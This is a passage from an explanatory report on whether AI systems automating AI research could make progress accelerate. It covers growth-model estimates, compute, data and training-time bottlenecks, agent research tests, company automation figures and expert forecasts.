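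The 49 percent figure shows that the present data cannot settle the matter. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, so it is probably the more important one to track. The simulation gives no date because its conditions describe what would eventually happen if the trends continued. Tadepalli's result is therefore compatible with the finding that AI systems do not yet speed up research enough.

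### How fast progress might become

Chan and colleagues estimate the speed of an acceleration using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9. They assume that AI has already taken over all AI research, that the AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of its software, and that nothing else limits it.

Averaged over three fields, those figures give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference, 0.39, determines how quickly progress speeds up. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

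Of these calculations, this one comes closest to predicting the speed of the next jump, but its timeline starts only when automation is complete, and it does not estimate when that will be. The estimates of r are also uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down instead.

The 1.5-year estimate could be wrong even if r is right. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. But researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work, and Tadepalli's model rules out any λ above 1. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but a forecaster needs more than r to predict how quickly.

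The calculation may be too conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI systems in one research test used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers if AI reached expert level without needing more computing power to run. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. How much they would speed up progress depends on whether there was enough useful work for them to do.

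### Experiments, data, training time and stubborn tasks

OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Millions of AI systems doing research might therefore spend much of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not remove that obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-size runs in the same proportion. But researchers can sometimes learn a lot from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's loss, and AI systems doing research might find better ways to do this.

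METR tested what happens when AI agents get a larger budget for one research task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Interviews with people who had worked on the task suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, with agents quickly taking the fruit they can reach. This evidence comes from only one task, and a better model might find further improvements.

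Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. Reinforcement learning depends less on such text, and it suits much of AI research because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. It is harder to use in biology, where experiments on living things are slow and expensive. This is another reason acceleration might begin in AI research and spread to other fields late, or not at all.

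Training also takes time, and the longest runs can last three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the last doubling takes about two weeks. To keep that pace, companies would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much shorter. Both are possible, but Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how far either could go.

Some tasks may resist automation. AI systems still fail some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. They may also be poor at judging which research directions are worth pursuing. Davidson and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, show that progress can in principle accelerate despite slow tasks if AI keeps learning new tasks quickly enough and improves both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain difficult or how much they will matter.

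### What the companies report

Some of the companies' figures show very fast change. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

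For the second figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It did not publish the categories or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the result.

Neither figure measures the speed of research. If AI took over work that had filled 26 percent of staff time, and people spent the saved time on the rest, they could do about 35 percent more work. That would be useful, but a smaller gain than the rise from 1 to 26 percent might suggest. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but writing code is only one part of research, and more lines do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

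A test of research judgement is more informative. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. If that improvement continues, AI may be able to do some of the work that people expected humans to keep doing the longest.

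The evidence that overall progress has sped up is weaker. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The ECI also rose fairly steadily over the two years to the summer of 2026, while companies were hiring quickly and buying many more chips. AI's help may have been too small to show up in these measures, or it may have made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

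In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast conflicts with the others less than the percentages suggest, because an AI system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.
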